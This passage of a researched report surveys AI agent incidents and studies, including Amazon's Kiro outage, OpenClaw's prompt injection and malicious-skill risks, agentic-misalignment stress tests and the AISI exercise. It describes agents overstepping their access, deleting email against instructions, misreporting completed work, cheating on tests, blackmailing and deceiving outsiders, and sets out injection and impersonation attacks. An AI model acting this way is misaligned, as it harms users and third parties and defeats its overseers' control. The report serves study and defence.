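| AI's part | One engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki; no fault involved AI-written code | "Gen-AI assisted changes" were among the contributing factors |
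| The meeting | A regular weekly operations meeting | Treadwell asked staff to attend, although attendance is normally optional |
| Approval rules | No new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools | Senior engineers must sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff; a 90-day "code safety reset" requires two reviews per change on 335 important systems |

Someone deleted the reference to AI from the briefing document before the meeting. Roytburg reports that the Financial Times saw both versions, and CNBC also reported the deletion. Whoever removed the reference may have wanted to hide AI's role, or may have found that the first draft overstated it. Amazon's later statement that only one of that week's outages involved AI is consistent with both explanations.

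Amazon's denial of new approval rules could be consistent with the reset, because requiring two reviews of every change is not a rule about AI. But the denial conflicts with the reported plan to require sign-off for junior and mid-level staff, unless Amazon dropped that plan after the note went out.

Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* quotes an internal description of failures in which two-person authorisation was "either lacking or bypassed". AWS had the same gap in December. In the wiki case, by contrast, the AI tool only gave advice and an engineer acted on it, so removing the tool's permissions would have made no difference. Limiting how far one engineer's change could spread would have reduced the damage.

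### Peer review and read-only access

The main change AWS announced after the December interruption was mandatory peer review for production access, alongside staff training. The Stack points out that AWS did not specify who counts as a "peer". Review works only if the reviewer reads the change. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were relying on AI so heavily that they "stop reviewing the code altogether".

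Somarouthu describes a team that runs the servers behind Kiro and relies more on restricting access. When an alarm goes off, the team's agent investigates through read-only AWS accounts and posts a diagnosis, and the engineer on call decides what to do. In one case, starting just after 2:30 on a Sunday morning, the agent took under 14 minutes. Reads make up 96.9% of its tool calls, so the team can put checks on the rest without slowing most of the work. Somarouthu doesn't present this design as a response to the December interruption, but an agent with only read access to an environment cannot delete it, even if it decides that deletion is the best repair.

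### How the label affects incident records

Public databases count the Kiro case as an AI incident despite Amazon's objection. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), another AI-generated entry, attributes the outage to a malfunction and calls Kiro's changes "unauthorized". That word is too strong, because the engineers reportedly allowed Kiro to make changes and the role permitted them. The AI Incident Database's *Incidente 1442* (2026) more carefully describes the event as reported and includes Amazon's denial. Its editors created the entry on 5 April 2026, more than three months after the interruption, and had to estimate when it happened.

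Both databases depend on the press, which learned of the case from employees who spoke anonymously. If a company files a similar case as user error and nobody leaks it, the case never enters the public count of AI failures. This labeling can also distort the company's own statistics. Suppose agents sent the harmful command in 20 of its 100 incidents, and it files all 20 as user error because an engineer's permissions were too broad. Its records would show no AI failures, and it could truthfully say that they contained no evidence against AI tools.

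Amazon has not always blamed the user when automation failed. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that the company attributed the October 2025 outage to a bug in its automation software. Amazon could argue that the October software had a defect, while Kiro worked as designed. But when a language model chooses a bad plan, there is usually no faulty line of code to find, so hardly any agent failure will count as "AI error" if the term requires such a bug.

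Counting every incident in which someone used AI would distort the record in the other direction, because it would group an AI tool's advice from an old wiki with an agent deleting a live system. A more useful record would list what sent the command, whose permissions it used, who approved it and which control was missing, and would address blame in a separate entry. When an agent inherits an engineer's permissions, a log that names only the engineer's role doesn't show which of them sent the command, which is one reason to give agents their own identities. To compare the error rates of people and agents, the company would also have to record how many changes each made without incident.

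## OpenClaw: an AI assistant with access to a whole computer

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI assistant that people install on their own computers and instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord. It can have access to everything its owner has, including files, email and saved passwords, whereas Kiro had the permissions of one engineer's role at Amazon. OpenClaw also reads emails and web pages written by strangers, and that text can change what it does. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version in November 2025, and its popularity surged in late January 2026. By 2 March it had 247,000 stars, or bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub.

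### What OpenClaw can reach

OpenClaw has no language model of its own, so the owner connects it to one, such as Claude or DeepSeek. A program called the gateway runs on the owner's computer, passes chat messages to the model and carries out the model's requests. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), those requests can include running commands and controlling a web browser. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* adds sending email, taking screenshots and operating desktop programs. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) explains that on a personal computer, OpenClaw can by default use every file, credential and service on the machine.

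OpenClaw also works when nobody is talking to it. Every 30 minutes the gateway prompts the model to go through a checklist, and the owner can schedule jobs such as a morning briefing.

OpenClaw's memory is a set of text files. Some hold the agent's instructions and a profile of its owner, and the gateway adds these to the model's input at every turn. Others hold long-term notes and a daily log. The agent can edit all of these files, including its own instructions.

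OpenClaw's memory is useful to an attacker. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, found in February that OpenClaw stored the owner's commands, text from websites and the output of extensions in the same way, without recording how far to trust each. In a test MITRE describes, a web page planted lasting instructions in text the model would read later, so the attacker could keep sending commands after the agent had left the page.

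Owners add abilities by installing skills, which are folders of written instructions for a task, sometimes with code. Most skills come from other users through a public registry, ClawHub, which held more than 56,000 when *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) appeared in July.

### Prompt injection and the dangerous combination

A language model receives everything as one stream of text: its standing instructions, the owner's request, and any email or web page it has opened. It cannot reliably distinguish instructions from material it is only meant to work on. Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in that material. The programmer Simon Willison named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, but a language model has no separate channel for data.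 OpenClaw puts markers around text from outside, but the markers are also text, and the model may still follow instructions between them.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three abilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Suppose Maria asks her assistant to summarise her new email. One message is an advert from a stranger that tells any AI assistant to reply with the next book on its owner's reading list. The assistant can open the list, has read the advert and can send email, so the stranger may learn what Maria plans to read.

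The same steps would work for a bank statement. If the assistant had no access to Maria's files, it would have nothing to send. If it never read strangers' email, it would not see the request, and if it could not send messages, the answer would stay on her computer.

OpenClaw normally has all three abilities. Kahadze's *OpenClaw at Work* describes a laboratory test in which a malicious web page led the agent to read local documents and send unauthorised messages. Kahadze's employer sells security testing, but Willison's argument predicts the same result.

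An attacker who wants to cause damage rather than steal data needs only untrusted content and one tool that can do harm, not all three. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fake marketing email that makes an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The owner misses the deadline even though no data leaves the computer.

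Their paper reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers could see the conversation beforehand, which real attackers usually can't. But in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent also hid it from the user, so the share of attempts that caused the harmful action may have been higher.

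Even the lowest rate is not very reassuring for an assistant that reads email all day. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 200 emails has about a 63% chance that at least one works.

### "Agents of Chaos"

In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues encouraged twenty AI researchers to try to break six OpenClaw agents over two weeks. Each agent had an email account, access to the chat service Discord, and its own virtual machine (an isolated computer rented from a hosting company). The agents could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The study describes eleven cases of failure or harm, and five more in which the test did not go as the researchers expected.

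In one of several failures involving email, a researcher sent a made-up password to an agent named Ash, which belonged to someone else, then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email. When she pressed it, it offered to reset its whole email setup, asked her rather than its owner to confirm, and went ahead. The reset cut Ash off from its email. Ash reported that the password was gone, but its owner found the message still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

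Another researcher claimed to be short of time, and Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. An agent named Jarvis refused to give out a Social Security number from an email, but sent the whole email, including the number, when asked for it.

Command access also led to other problems. Ash, asked by a researcher to monitor a file, started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. A researcher told two agents to answer each other, and they were still talking after nine days. Another agent's mail server stopped working after about ten emails with large attachments.

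In the most serious failure, a researcher took over Ash by changing his Discord display name to that of its owner. Ash noticed in the existing channel that the account number was different and refused his requests, but in a new private channel it accepted the name, deleted its own memory and instruction files, and gave him administrative access.

The agents also resisted many attacks. One refused more than 14 versions of a trick that used fake authority tags, and it also refused instructions hidden in an image. Another would not edit stored emails directly, even though a researcher pointed out that it had the technical access.

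The study shows that these failures can happen but does not estimate how often. OpenClaw was also at an early stage; its scheduled jobs often failed to run, and the agents frequently needed help with their setup. According to OpenClaw's own security guidance, the software is designed for one trusted operator, and people who don't trust each other should not share an agent. That is a fair reply to the takeover, because a personal assistant need not answer strangers on Discord, but a weaker one to the email failures, because any assistant that manages an inbox will read messages from people its owner has never met.

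### The deleted inbox

The best-known OpenClaw accident involved no attacker. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had let an agent manage a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. In February 2026 she connected it to her real inbox and asked what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting email anyway. TechBriefly (2026) quotes her as saying that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini, the computer running the agent, "like I was defusing a bomb".

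Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's explanation that the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. Yue says her instruction was lost in this step. She had also tried beforehand to delete every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files, and thought she might have missed one. Compaction explains why the agent stopped waiting, but a leftover instruction to be proactive would help explain why it started deleting.

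Accounts of the damage vary. TechBriefly reports more than 200 deleted emails, and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says hundreds. The title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "tried to delete" them. Fortune (2026) quotes a speaker at a Barcelona trade fair as saying that Yue had lost her entire inbox, but none of the other accounts supports this.

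To guard against forgetting, OpenClaw prompts the model to save important information to its memory files before compaction, but the model has to recognise that an instruction is important. A project maintainer who writes as VelvetShark advises owners to put lasting rules in the files instead of the chat, so compaction can't remove them. The maintainer adds that "prompts aren't enforcement", as PocketOS's ignored rules and Replit's code freeze also showed.

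Enforced read-only access would not have hindered Yue at this stage, because she had asked only for suggestions, which require reading email but not deleting it. It would also have prevented the agent from deleting her email even if it lost her instruction.

### Exposed installations and malicious skills

Some owners left their agents open to the internet. On 25 January 2026, according to MITRE, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels that anyone could reach. He could read credentials for connected services and run commands through the agent. ClawDocs' *Security Overview*, an unofficial list of security research dating from February, cites later counts by the company SecurityScorecard, which range from 40,214 to more than 135,000 exposed installations. SecurityScorecard identified them by the icon that a control panel shows in a browser tab. That method finds panels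 that are visible from outside, but some may have required a password.

Attackers could also use skills. According to MITRE, a skill runs with all of the agent's privileges, and because it consists partly of written directions, an attacker can use it to instruct the agent to do something harmful without exploiting a software bug. On 26 January researchers demonstrated this with a poisoned skill that could run any code on a user's computer. They used weaknesses in the registry to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.

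Criminals were soon doing the same. ClawDocs credits Koi Security with finding 341 malicious skills. It also lists a study by Snyk, another security company, that found flaws in 36% of skills, including 283 that leaked credentials. The two figures measure different things, because a flawed skill may simply be the work of a careless author. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more malicious skills, two of which stole data from Macs.

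OpenClaw loads skills in response to requests, so the user may not choose which skill it uses. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* describes how, when OpenClaw is unsure which skill a request means, it searches the ClawHub registry and takes the top result. This is risky because the registry has tens of thousands of skills written by unknown people.

### Bans, fixes and the state of defences

Some organisations decided against using OpenClaw at all. ClawDocs reports that the research firm Gartner called it an "unacceptable cybersecurity risk" and advised companies to block downloads. In March 2026 the Chinese government restricted its use in state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, while several local governments were announcing measures to build an industry around it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was testing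 a product based on it.

The project has since fixed many of the ordinary security faults. On 1 February a researcher reported that one click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the owner's computer. In September, ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) described a review by the security firm Trail of Bits that confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical. The project had fixed all those it could act on. One lesson was that the software should recheck permissions during long tasks, so that an agent loses access as soon as its owner revokes it.

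The default settings reduce some risks but not others. According to OpenClaw's *Security* page, as of November 2026, a normal installation accepts connections only from the same computer, and most chat channels send an unknown person a pairing code instead of passing their message to the agent. Those defaults would keep an owner's control panel from being exposed as some were in January. But an agent with the messaging tool can still send messages across conversations and chat services unless the owner restricts it, so one of Willison's three conditions is still met.

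Version 2.0 came out on 30 August. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists shared cloud sessions and a rebuilt browser app among the changes. The Register, a technology news site, objected that the release made OpenClaw easier to install without making it secure by default. The sandbox, an isolated space for running commands, was still off unless the owner turned it on.

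Prompt injection is harder to fix than any of these faults. Shapira and colleagues call it a structural feature of such systems, and OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* page says it remains unsolved. The page recommends using the newest and strongest models as the first defence, and also enforcing limits wherever the owner could not accept the damage. In the competition, larger Claude models resisted more attacks than smaller ones, which supports choosing a stronger model within that family. Across companies, the link between ability and resistance was weak, so a more capable model from another developer may be easier to attack.

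Security also depends on the product built around the model. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tested OpenClaw and five related products. None of its attempts to obtain credentials from OpenClaw succeeded, but 85.71% of those against a variant called QClaw did. Judging by the percentages, there may have been as few as 14 tests for each product, so small differences in the results mean little, but the difference between OpenClaw and QClaw is large.

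In October, *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 realistic computer tasks in which the agent could run any command. Attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 3.2% to 41.9% depending on the model. The average includes small and old models, so it overstates the risk with the best current ones.

On a set of cases where attacks usually worked, filters designed to catch harmful chat messages let about 44% of attacks through. Stronger instructions to the model cut the attacks' success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, but also made some models worse at their ordinary tasks. If an owner relied on instructions alone, about one attack in seven would still succeed in those cases.

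In November, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) showed that a group of AI agents sharing notes could still find prompt injections that work against the leading models. More capable models were better at these attacks, so progress in AI helps attackers as well as defenders.

### What users want from broad access

Forrester's *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data* calls OpenClaw "magical" for individual power users. Its analyst could not find enough uses at home to justify the access, but saw dozens of uses at work. Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such tools, also says OpenClaw is an always available assistant that works.

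Much of OpenClaw's usefulness comes from doing things nobody planned for. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, by the university group behind "Agents of Chaos", describes agents that install the tools they need and keep working between conversations. In the study, one agent set up an email service over several hours by comparing providers, finding the right software and correcting its mistakes. An agent with a fixed list of approved tools could not have done that. Requiring the owner to approve every command would also prevent most work while the owner is asleep.

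| Limit | What it prevents | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only email | Deleting, forwarding and replying | Automatic filing and replies |
| No web browsing | Instructions hidden in web pages | Research, price comparisons and bookings |
| Messages to the owner only | Sending private data to strangers | Dealing with shops, clients and colleagues |
| A separate computer with its own accounts | Access to personal files and saved passwords | Work on those files, unless the owner copies them over |
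| A second agent without tools that reads and summarises outside text | Most hostile text reaching the agent that can act | Details missing from the summary |

OpenClaw's documentation recommends the last arrangement. It reduces the risk without removing it, because a hidden instruction could survive in the summary.

How much usefulness an owner loses by limiting the assistant's access depends on the job. Yue needed only read access, and a person who wants a daily news summary doesn't need to share any private data. An assistant that reads invitations, checks a calendar and sends replies has to meet all three of Willison's conditions, and no setting can make that job entirely safe. One of OpenClaw's maintainers has warned that the project is too dangerous for people who don't understand how to run a command line.

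An experienced user could reasonably accept that risk for their own data, but an inbox also holds other people's data. The emails that Jarvis disclosed included a personal secret of someone other than its owner. After the two-week study, a researcher posing as Ash's owner told Ash to spread a false accusation against a fictional man, and the message reached people on Ash's contact list within minutes.

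## Experiments in which models misuse the access they are given

Most of the harm in "Agents of Chaos" began with a person manipulating an agent. Many other experiments have no attacker. Researchers give a model a task and some access, then record whether it uses that access in ways nobody authorised. They can also count the runs in which nothing went wrong, which news reports of accidents leave out.

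### The insider experiments of 2025

In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments on what it calls agentic misalignment, in which an agent deliberately does harm to reach its goal or to keep itself running. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) describes them as stress tests in simulated companies. The models had access to email, and in each scenario the company either was about to replace the model or had plans that conflicted with the goal it had given the model.

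The experiments on 16 leading models produced blackmail and corporate espionage. A scenario involving an emergency alert also produced what jeybird248's *Literature Review* calls "lethal inaction". Nobody had asked the models to do harm or used trick prompts to cause it.

A model that can both read and send a company's email can commit blackmail without breaking into anything, because it can find a secret in the messages and then send a threat. With read-only access, it could still find the secret but would have no way to use it.

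The results showed that models from several developers could behave this way, but the researchers had built the scenarios to put the models under pressure. A year later, a test designed for another purpose produced similar behaviour.

### A 2026 test that reached real people

On 28 July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had been running a hacking exercise in which agents searched a simulated network for a protected piece of data. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

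In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise that targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who reviewed it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

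The nine Mythos 5 runs are weaker evidence than they seem of how often the model misuses its access. One agent took most of the actions during a single long effort, and it left public messages offering to collaborate. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

AISI concludes that the agent was trying to complete its task and that deception was a by-product. In some runs a mistake in the instructions had convinced the agent that no permitted solution existed, but in others it had everything it needed and still went outside the exercise. The instructions did not forbid deceiving outsiders, because AISI had not thought that models with safety training needed to be told this.

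The agents needed the internet only to download tools, but their access let them contact anyone. Access to a list of permitted download sites would have been enough for the task. AISI also reports that no agent broke out of its isolated machine, but none tried to, so the incident provides little evidence of how strong that barrier was.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems during Anthropic's own tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. These figures cannot be used to calculate an accident rate, because most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access.

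Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes a critic, Nathan Calvin, who says that Anthropic wrote to Congress calling such incidents "a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. The configuration error explains how the models reached real systems, but it can't explain the AISI incident in the same way, because AISI had connected its agents to the internet on purpose.

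### Cheating that spreads between agents

The AISI agents that reused another agent's accounts raise the question of whether one agent's misconduct makes others more likely to misbehave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by cheating instead of doing the work.

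Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test contained a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not finish the task. An agent could always be honest by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the fault. It cheated if it wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

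Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. The table gives the share that cheated after seeing different records. The figures come from several experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
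|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| An accepted cheat, with an honest teammate's warning in the team chat | 82% |
| A cheat without a label, with the same warning | 20% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Agents seem to get both permission and a method from the record left by other agents. They copied the same code far more often when the record called it accepted, which suggests they treat that label as permission. A third of agents copied a cheat even after a reviewer had rejected it, perhaps because the record still showed them how to do it.

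A single sentence could have a similar effect on agents working alone. When Vaid told them that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who saw an empty team record without that sentence. The sentence was true and would look harmless in a company's instructions.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of that gap could come from conditions neighbours shared, such as a problem that was especially tempting to cheat on. The experiments that changed only the record are better evidence that seeing cheating makes agents more likely to cheat.

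Cheating did not always spread or persist. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen an accepted cheat. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had previously seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. The gap was smaller, at 39% against 32%, when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. No agent in the networks cheated on the second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

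### Many agents running one service

These results undermine the assumption that when a company runs many agents on one service, their errors are independent. Suppose ten agents look after a website, and each has a 7% chance of taking a forbidden shortcut, such as silencing an alarm to close a ticket. If they work separately, the company should expect 0.7 shortcuts on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.93^10, or about 52%. But if one agent takes the shortcut, the ticket system marks its ticket "resolved" and the other nine agents read it, then at Vaid's 94% rate the company should expect eight or nine of them to silence an alarm too.

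Real agents may copy less, because the 94% comes from one model on one kind of task. But agents commonly share tickets, code and notes to avoid repeating each other's work, as with the tracker that lets ten of Amazon's agents file one escalation. A bad solution can spread through the same records, and it spreads further if an automatic check accepts it.

Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before acceptance. When one teammate had cheated and the record carried no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when given no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. The results with fresh agents also suggest starting each job with a new agent and a clean record, though a company would lose some useful memory.

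The risk also depends on which permissions the agents share. If all ten can silence any alarm, one bad example puts every alarm at risk. Agents that can silence alarms only on their own servers can still copy the habit from one another, but a separate check on a few critical alarms would limit the damage.

### Language models in a simulated control room

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when language models run the control room of a simulated nuclear plant. Five agents took the roles of a human crew, including a senior operator, a reactor operator and a safety adviser. They had to preserve six critical safety functions, the conditions that keep the plant safe. Low-impact actions took effect at once, while riskier ones needed approval from a simple program standing in for a human.

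An attacker posing as a regulator, a manager, a supplier or another AI system sent the crew messages for up to ten turns. The run ended as soon as the plant lost a safety function. The simulator determined this from the state of the plant, so the result didn't depend on another model's rating of what the agents had written.

Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded attacks against four models, each of which played the whole crew. The plant lost a safety function in 8.7% of sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5, 11.4% with GPT-5.4 mini and with Qwen3.5, and 12.1% with Gemma 4. In a larger test, with new attacks generated for each model, the plant lost a safety function in 37.5% of sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 23.7% with GPT-5.4 mini. Recorded attacks probably understate the danger from an attacker who can adjust to the crew's replies.

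These failure rates were measured under attack, so they don't show how often the models would fail on an ordinary shift. None of the four models was its developer's strongest, and the plant was a text simulator without realistic physics. A real reactor also has automatic protection that doesn't rely on the crew.

With ten guardrails and the AI safety adviser switched on, attacks starting from normal operation succeeded in 1.4% of sessions against GPT-5.4 mini and 43.1% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude's rate fell to 33.3% without the adviser. The adviser ran on the same model as the crew, and Claude's adviser approved many requests from impostors that GPT's adviser vetoed. These figures come from one setting and one random seed, and the paper warns against relying on their exact size. Still, a plant owner could not assume that a safeguard tested with one model would protect another.

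Lee and colleagues also stress that no attack defeated all four models, while 50 of the 149 defeated at least one, and call the failures "nearly disjoint". This is close to what independent failures would produce at the same success rates, with about 55 attacks expected to defeat at least one model and almost certainly none defeating all four. Roughly independent failures are still better than the shared faults in the tests of AI-written programs, and they support the paper's suggestion of having different models check each other. The suggested panel would act only if all four models agreed, which might have blocked every recorded attack. But an attacker who knew about the panel could write messages to fool all four, and waiting for unanimity may be too slow in an emergency.

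Research on electricity grids has so far concentrated on whether agents can do the job. *Grid-Agent* (2025) used language models to correct faults on simulated grids, trying each change in isolation and reversing it automatically if it failed. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) ran a pilot on a standard 39-node test grid that required agents to find pairs of failures that would overload the lines and then propose a remedy. The agents differed in whether they stopped searching too early and whether they backed their claims with evidence. A grid operator would need to know both before worrying about deliberate misuse, since an agent that stops searching early may report a vulnerable grid as safe.

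### How well do the tests predict real deployments?

The 2025 scenarios were contrived, and few companies will ever threaten to replace an agent while giving it the means to resist. These tests measure how often a model does harm once it is in such a situation. To estimate the risk in deployment, we have to multiply that rate by how often the situation arises. If one task in 10,000 puts an agent under comparable pressure, and it then does harm half the time, it does harm in one task in 20,000. For a company whose agents handle a million tasks a month, that is 50 harmful acts a month. Nobody has good figures for how often such situations arise, so a harm rate from a stress test can't be used as a forecast of harm in deployment.

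Situations like those contrived for experiments can also arise by accident. AISI's mistaken instructions led some agents to conclude that they could succeed only by going outside the exercise. An impossible deadline or a missing permission could have the same effect in a company. At PocketOS, a credential mismatch prompted an agent to look for another token.

A related objection is that some tests force a model to choose between failure and harm, so it may do things it would avoid if it could ask for help. This is a reasonable criticism of tests that offer only those two options. But Vaid's agents could always report the fault, and most of those that had seen a cheat accepted did not report it.

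The hardest objection to answer is that models can recognise a test. A model may behave worse than it would in real use if it thinks it is playing a game, and better if it thinks it is being watched. AISI can't say when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and describes the evidence as mixed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the same nine runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may be better trained, or they may be more aware that they are being tested.

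An agent with access to production systems can do real damage even if it wrongly believes it is in a test. The agents in Anthropic's four incidents had been told that everything around them was simulated, but they reached real systems. PocketOS's agent said it had guessed that its deletion would affect only staging.

Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* reports that four Claude models from 2026 never sabotaged the safety research they were given unless the testers had already started the sabotage. This is encouraging evidence against the idea that models misuse access whenever they get the chance, but a clean result sets only an upper limit on how often they do. If a model does no harm in 300 independent runs, its true rate of harm could still be as high as 1%, and it might behave differently when nobody is testing it. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about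 risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that no test before deployment can detect an "agentic insider threat". This is true only because the survey defines such an agent as one that behaves well under evaluation and differently once deployed. The definition doesn't show that any such agent exists, but it gives a reason to keep monitoring agents after they pass their tests and to limit the damage they could do if the tests were wrong.

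### What a "low" estimate of risk rests on

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the risk from the company's own models. The rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's report first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without being noticed. It then argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

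METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

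The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. Reviews that a company can veto are likely to be more favorable to it, so the criticism in this one deserves some weight.

A risk that is low because models are limited will rise as they improve, unless safeguards improve too. There are signs that models' limits are providing less protection. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), based on much more access than before, covered AI systems that speed up AI research. METR again found that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

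Access can also make up for a lack of ability. A model that isn't skilled enough to break into a power company's control system can still get in if an engineer gives it the password. The power company therefore can't use Anthropic's estimate to judge how safe it would be to give a model the password. The estimate also concerns catastrophes, which would hardly include the loss of PocketOS's database. Many of the safeguards in the report, including the detailed monitoring, cover Anthropic's internal use of its models, so the power company would have to supply its own.

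## Cooling plants run by machine learning within fixed limits

A plant owner can let AI run equipment without giving it full access to the control system. In 2018 Google was using machine learning, software that learns from data instead of following hand-written rules, to run the cooling in several of its data centres. The AI could choose only settings that met the operators' safety constraints, and the old controls could take over at any time. Engineers have since used related designs in commercial buildings, a chemical plant and a gas plant. The published results are good, though most come from the companies that built the systems.

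### Google's data centres

Google's first version, in 2016, only gave advice. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that operators found it too much work to carry out the recommendations themselves and asked whether the AI could do it. In the new version, these steps repeat every five minutes:

1. An AI system in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors in the cooling plant.
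2. Neural networks predict the energy use and temperatures that would follow from each possible combination of settings.
3. The AI discards combinations that would break a safety constraint, and those it has low confidence in.
4. It sends the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use to the data centre.
5. The data centre's local control system checks the settings against its own constraints and applies them.

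Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, each of which helps with a different problem.

| Safeguard | Problem it helps with |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimates | The prediction is poor because conditions are unfamiliar |
| Two-layer verification, in the cloud and on site | The AI or one list of constraints has an error |
| Continuous monitoring | Settings that looked safe turn out not to be |
| Automatic failover to a neutral state | A constraint breaks and nobody is there to react |
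| Smooth transfer during a failover | A sudden change would disturb the equipment |
| Constant communication between cloud and plant | The connection drops and the AI goes silent |
| Conventional rules as a backup | The servers still need cooling when the AI is off |
| Human override | An operator sees something the software missed |

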